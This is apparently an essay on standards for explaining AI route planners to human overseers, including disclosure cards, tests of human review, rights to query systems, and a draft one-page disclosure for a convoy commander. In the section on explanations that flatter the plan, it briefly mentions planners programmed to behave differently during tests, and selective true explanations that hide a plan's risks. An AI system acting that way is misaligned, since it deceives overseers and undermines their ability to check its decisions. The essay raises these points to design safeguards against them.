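| Right to query | Legislature, regulator or court | Inspect logs and send unannounced queries | A service that nobody has the time or skill to use | Too slow for most live decisions |

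### Required contents

A list of required contents is easy to enforce, but suppliers can satisfy it with empty wording. For example, a supplier could write "Flood risk may vary with conditions" under "uncertainty", which is no use to the convoy commander. A better rule would require suppliers to give a figure, a range and the number of days of records they are based on.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. Its cards add information about an explanation's robustness and validity, and instructions for reading it. A card for the convoy might state which average forecast a SHAP score of +12 is measured against, and warn against reading the score as advice.

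Such instructions help only if readers follow them. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses a procedure that could test whether they do. Participants had two minutes to study an explanation of a decision about an applicant, then tried to answer four questions from that explanation alone. The researchers included questions the explanation could not answer. A similar test for convoy commanders could give them only the slope of 1.2 minutes per point and ask whether the convoy will meet the deadline.

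A list could also require information that planners rarely give. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, want people to learn how far equally good models disagree about their case. Suppose ten flood models fit the river records equally well. Seven put today's risk below the switching point of 42%, which favours the bridge, and three put it above. Whichever route is right, at least three of the ten models lead to the wrong one. Unless the planner's builders had a good reason to prefer the model they chose, they had at least a 30% chance of choosing one that gives the wrong route. A commander would learn more from this than from "confidence: high", but providing it would require building nine more models.

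An air traffic controller with two minutes can't read an explanation that includes all of this. Each extra line also makes the others harder to find, so the list of what an explanation should contain needs a maximum length as well as a minimum.

### Required questions

A buyer's contract could list questions the planner must answer, such as the six that Fox and colleagues propose. An examiner would ask the planner these questions in prepared cases and check the answers by rerunning the software, so stock phrases would fail the test.

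A supplier could still meet the standard without explaining anything useful. If the question is just "why not another plan?", the planner can compare the route over the bridge with a pointless detour. The standard should therefore let users name the alternative they want compared. It should also require the planner to report whether it proved that no such plan exists or ran out of time while searching, a distinction that the software by Krarup and colleagues does not make.

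Users may not know what to ask. In a pilot study for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which describes a tool that answers questions about plans in ordinary language, lay users struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers added a component that suggests questions. Suggestions save users effort, but in a commercial product they would also let the supplier steer users away from a plan's weaknesses.

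A user under time pressure has to think of a question, wait for an answer and then compare two plans. The wait was usually a few seconds in the tests by Krarup and colleagues, but nearly two minutes at worst. A planner could avoid this wait by working out answers to the most common questions in advance.

### Testing people with the planner

Neither list shows whether anyone decides better as a result. In a performance test, users review a set of plans, some of them wrong, and the tester counts the users' mistakes.

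The share of correct decisions is a poor measure by itself. Suppose the planner is wrong in 15 of 40 cases, the same error rate as in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. Anna, a user, accepts all 25 good plans and catches 7 of the 15 bad ones. She makes 32 correct decisions, or 80%, but misses 8 errors. The table compares her with two other users.

| User | Good plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions |
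|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who seldom objects | 25 of 25 (100%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Ben, who objects more often | 20 of 25 (80%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Carl, who accepts everything | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

Anna and Ben have the same total, but if accepting a wrong plan does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, Anna's mistakes do 32 units of harm and Ben's do 17. The total also depends heavily on how often the planner is wrong. If it were wrong in only 2 of 40 cases, Carl would score 95% by accepting every plan without reading anything, while Ben would still score about 80%.

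Researchers can already score acceptance and rejection separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts how often people accept correct advice, reject correct advice, accept incorrect advice and reject incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the hit rate (the share of correct advice that people accept) and the false alarm rate (the share of incorrect advice that they accept). Anna's rates are 100% and 53%. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that counting how often people agree with an AI, or switch to its answer, doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

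A standard could set a minimum for each rate. The right minimums depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so the regulator or buyer should choose them before seeing any results.

One person's score on fifteen wrong plans is not enough to judge a display. Anna's 47% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 73%. The test needs many users, and some of them should see plans without explanations, because a high score might only mean that the users were skilled.

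The tester also has to decide which plans count as wrong. If the flood risk really was 5% and the commander could tolerate that, the bridge was a sound choice even if it flooded. The tester should therefore judge each plan by its aims and by what people could have known at the time. The wrong plans should include some that missed a better alternative and some that were based on incomplete data.

*READY or Not* (2026) treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, and assesses a particular combination of people and software rather than the software alone. The organisation that uses the planner therefore has good reason to run the test, and to repeat it after changing the display or the staff. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a regulator is no better able than a customer to verify a person's ability to override an AI system. According to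 the paper, contracts will settle the matter, if anything does, until the EU's postponed duties apply. Test results would at least give both parties to a contract something to check.

Better explanations won't fix every low score. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Explanations mainly help with knowledge. A dispatcher who needs a supervisor's permission to reject a plan may keep accepting bad plans no matter how clear the display is.

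Suppliers could pass the test without improving anything by choosing obvious errors, or by testing people who expect a third of the plans to be wrong. Checks during normal work would make this harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of cases in which people agreed with the system, to find out whether they were approving its advice automatically. It also suggests having people form their own judgement before seeing the advice, and write down their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. The last two measures would suit a commander with an hour to decide, but probably not a controller with two minutes.

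The test itself should use the real time limit. At two minutes per plan, 40 plans would take each user 80 minutes.

### A right to query the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes "evidentiary rights" for people whom an algorithm has refused something important, such as a job, a loan or a home. They would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their case and see how the result changed, without seeing inside the model. The organisation would have to run these tests on the same version of the model that made the original decision.

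In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, applies for a job and scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference, though it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination.

To support the proposal, Stewart examined 168 legal cases involving algorithms. Of the cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of 109 when they obtained some evidence about the system, but only 1 of 11 when they obtained none. Among challengers with evidence, 92% to 94% won whether they received a detailed explanation, a partial one or none.

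Stewart warns that these figures probably reflect which cases lawyers choose to bring, and don't show that evidence causes success. The figures also call for caution because one person classified all the cases, and the number of finished cases without evidence is 11 in one table and 13 in another. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so strong cases were more likely to count as cases with evidence.

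Freiesleben and colleagues give a logical argument that explanations alone are not enough. Suppose an explanation shows that more rain would make the planner favour the bridge more strongly. The commander knows that rain should count against the bridge, so the flood model must be wrong somewhere near today's conditions. But its estimate for today may still be right, and most models have errors somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even when the user's intuition is correct, LIME, counterfactual explanations and another common method can establish only that the model is wrong somewhere near the case being explained.

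They describe three better grounds for reversing a decision: disagreement between equally good models, as with the ten flood models; incorrect input data, such as a faulty gauge reading; and important evidence that the model didn't consider, such as the weight limit. To find out whether an incorrect input mattered, people would need to rerun the model with the correct value.

Legislatures could create such a right, but courts and regulators might not have to wait for new legislation. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this kind of evidence, and Stewart suggests that EU conformity assessments could require a testing interface. Stewart roughly estimates that the interface would add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system, but acknowledges that the right could have no practical effect if people lack the time or knowledge to use it.

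### From affected people to decision-makers

These proposals are for people affected by decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, even assume for simplicity that no human makes the final decision. Some parts would be useful to decision-makers too:

| Part of the proposals | Use to affected people | Use to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing their own queries | Finding grounds for an appeal | Naming the alternative they have in mind |
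| Limit of 50 queries | Prevents people from working out how to game the system | Rarely needed within one organisation |
| Keeping the version that made the decision | Preserves evidence | Useful for reviews after an accident |
| Tests that vary age, name or similar traits | Central to discrimination claims | Relevant to staff rosters, but not to convoy routes |
| An answer within days or weeks | Faster than a lawsuit | Too slow for live decisions |

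The two groups also need different amounts of evidence. A commander can reject the bridge on suspicion alone, so an error at a rainfall level close to today's would be a good reason to telephone someone there. An applicant refused a job or a loan has to persuade someone else that the decision may be wrong, and an error in a similar case would not be enough to overturn it.

Huang and Grote also point out that counterfactual questions can be a slow way to find a mistake. In one example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts or income is wrong. She could find the error much faster by reading the record than by testing altered versions of her application. A planner should likewise show the gauge reading before offering to vary it, because a commander who has just driven past the river may see at once that the reading is wrong.

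### Experts who help choose the questions

Choosing good questions takes expertise. Huang and Grote compare it to a medical appointment about a headache. The patient knows their own habits but not which ones could cause the pain, so the doctor has to ask. Huang and Grote propose that case workers who know the model, the field and earlier disputes should help people decide what to test. Stewart gives the example of testing for housing discrimination in the United States, where trained testers, not home seekers, submit pairs of applications that differ in one trait.

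In a control room, a planning specialist on each shift could play this role. The specialist would know, for example, that the planner can't consider a split convoy, and could suggest working out that option by hand. When decisions take two minutes, the specialist would have to choose a few standard questions in advance.

Experts may have interests of their own. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) recommends considering who funds independent auditors, and suggests that group representatives should perhaps have a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent. An expert employed by the planner's supplier would have a conflict of interest, so the buyer should pay for the expert's help.

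### Explanations that flatter the plan

A supplier can give a misleading explanation without saying anything false. For example, it could truthfully say that the bridge is 26 minutes faster on average and would remain the recommended route even if the flood risk doubled, without mentioning that the convoy has a 20% chance of missing its deadline.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision are ambiguous enough for a provider to find ones that nobody can successfully challenge. Huang and Grote describe the same problem with counterfactuals, many of which can be true at once. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that he would have got the job with another year of experience, and leave out that he would also have got it if he were white.

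A supplier and a commander have less reason to oppose each other, since both usually want the convoy to arrive. But a supplier may win more business if users accept more plans, and an authority that has to defend a plan in court may prefer explanations that support the plan. A standard could address these incentives in three ways.

Independent queries let a user or auditor choose what to ask. A supplier might program the planner to behave differently during tests, so Stewart recommends running unannounced tests with unusual inputs and imposing penalties for treating test queries differently.

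Logged inputs prevent a supplier from changing the account after something goes wrong, but they don't prevent a selective explanation on the day of the decision. Stewart would require organisations to keep logs for three years, and would presume in the challenger's favour if they had not kept the original version of the model.

**Fixed question sets** deal with selection directly. In Stewart's proposal, regulators would specify a minimum set of tests that uses about 10 to 15 of the 50 queries, and the individual would choose the rest. For planners, the set could include the chance of missing each deadline and the best alternative for meeting it. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) supports this kind of requirement, proposing that explanations should describe possible consequences before anyone asks and should account for people's attitudes to risk instead of assuming that only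 averages matter.

Suppliers can prepare for questions they know in advance, so users also need to choose some of the questions themselves. None of these measures would reveal a weight limit missing from the planner's data.

### Adjusting for role, stakes and time

One person rarely needs every kind of explanation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that oversight may involve several people, levels of management or organisations. An air traffic controller might see only the proposed action, the safety margin and one warning. A commander with an hour could read a page and ask questions, while an accident investigator could spend weeks studying the logs.

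A public authority needs to know about its staff as well as the algorithm. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest inferring caseworkers' apparent goals from their decisions, then comparing those goals with the authority's own. They also suggest that an authority could choose the algorithm that would do best under the worst overrides its staff might make.

Stewart would give people full access to testing for decisions about jobs, housing and health care, more limited access for insurance and education, and only general information about advertising. Setting rights by field would be too crude for planners, since the same route planner might plan deliveries of bread and blood on the same day. A better rule would consider how much harm a failure could do and whether anyone could still reverse the decision.

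High stakes and short deadlines often occur together. In those cases, it seems reasonable to let the planner show less while still recording as much as usual. The organisation should then prepare more beforehand, through user tests and rehearsed questions.

### A one-page disclosure for the convoy

This draft is for a commander with a few minutes to read it and assumes the flood risk comes from ten days of river records. The last column gives the grounds for including each line, not the source of its figures. "Evidence" means similar information improved decisions in at least one experiment. "Judgement" means the case for including the line rests on interviews, calculations or argument.

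| Line | What the commander reads | Grounds for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Take the bridge. | Evidence: people chose better with recommendations in a vehicle task |
| Reason | The planner minimises average travel time, which is 64 minutes by the bridge and 90 by the long road. | Evidence: reasons improved decisions in several experiments, but not all |
| Possible results | The trip takes 40 minutes if the bridge is clear and 160 if it floods. | Judgement |
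| Deadline | There is a 20% chance of arriving after the 100-minute deadline. The planner did not consider the deadline. | Judgement: results on probabilities and confidence figures conflict |
| Main doubt | The 20% comes from ten comparable days, two of them with floods. The true risk could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. | Evidence, but weak: naming uncertainties helped people reject wrong plans in one experiment |
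| Alternative | The long road takes 90 minutes in any weather and meets the deadline. | Evidence, but indirect: learning which wishes conflict helped people find better plans |
| Switching point | The planner would choose the long road if the flood risk were above 42%. | Judgement |
| Worth checking | If checking the bridge takes ten minutes or less, the convoy can still reach the hospital in time by the long road. | Judgement |
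| Sources | The flood risk comes from river records. Nobody has reported on the bridge today. | Judgement |
| Not considered | The planner has no weight limit for the bridge and cannot split the convoy. | Judgement |

A commander in a hurry should first see the recommendation, the deadline, the main doubt and the alternative. The line on sources should mention only facts the commander can interpret, since showing the age of the fog report backfired in Wright and colleagues' experiment.

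The planner can't produce the last line on its own. The buyer's experts could supply a checklist of facts that usually matter on a road, such as weight limits, widths and closures, and the planner could then report which ones it lacks. They would also have to list common actions that the planner can't consider, such as splitting the convoy.

The buyer could test a line by giving some users the full page and others the page without that line. "Main doubt" and "Not considered" would be good lines to test first, because "Main doubt" might distract commanders from "Not considered".
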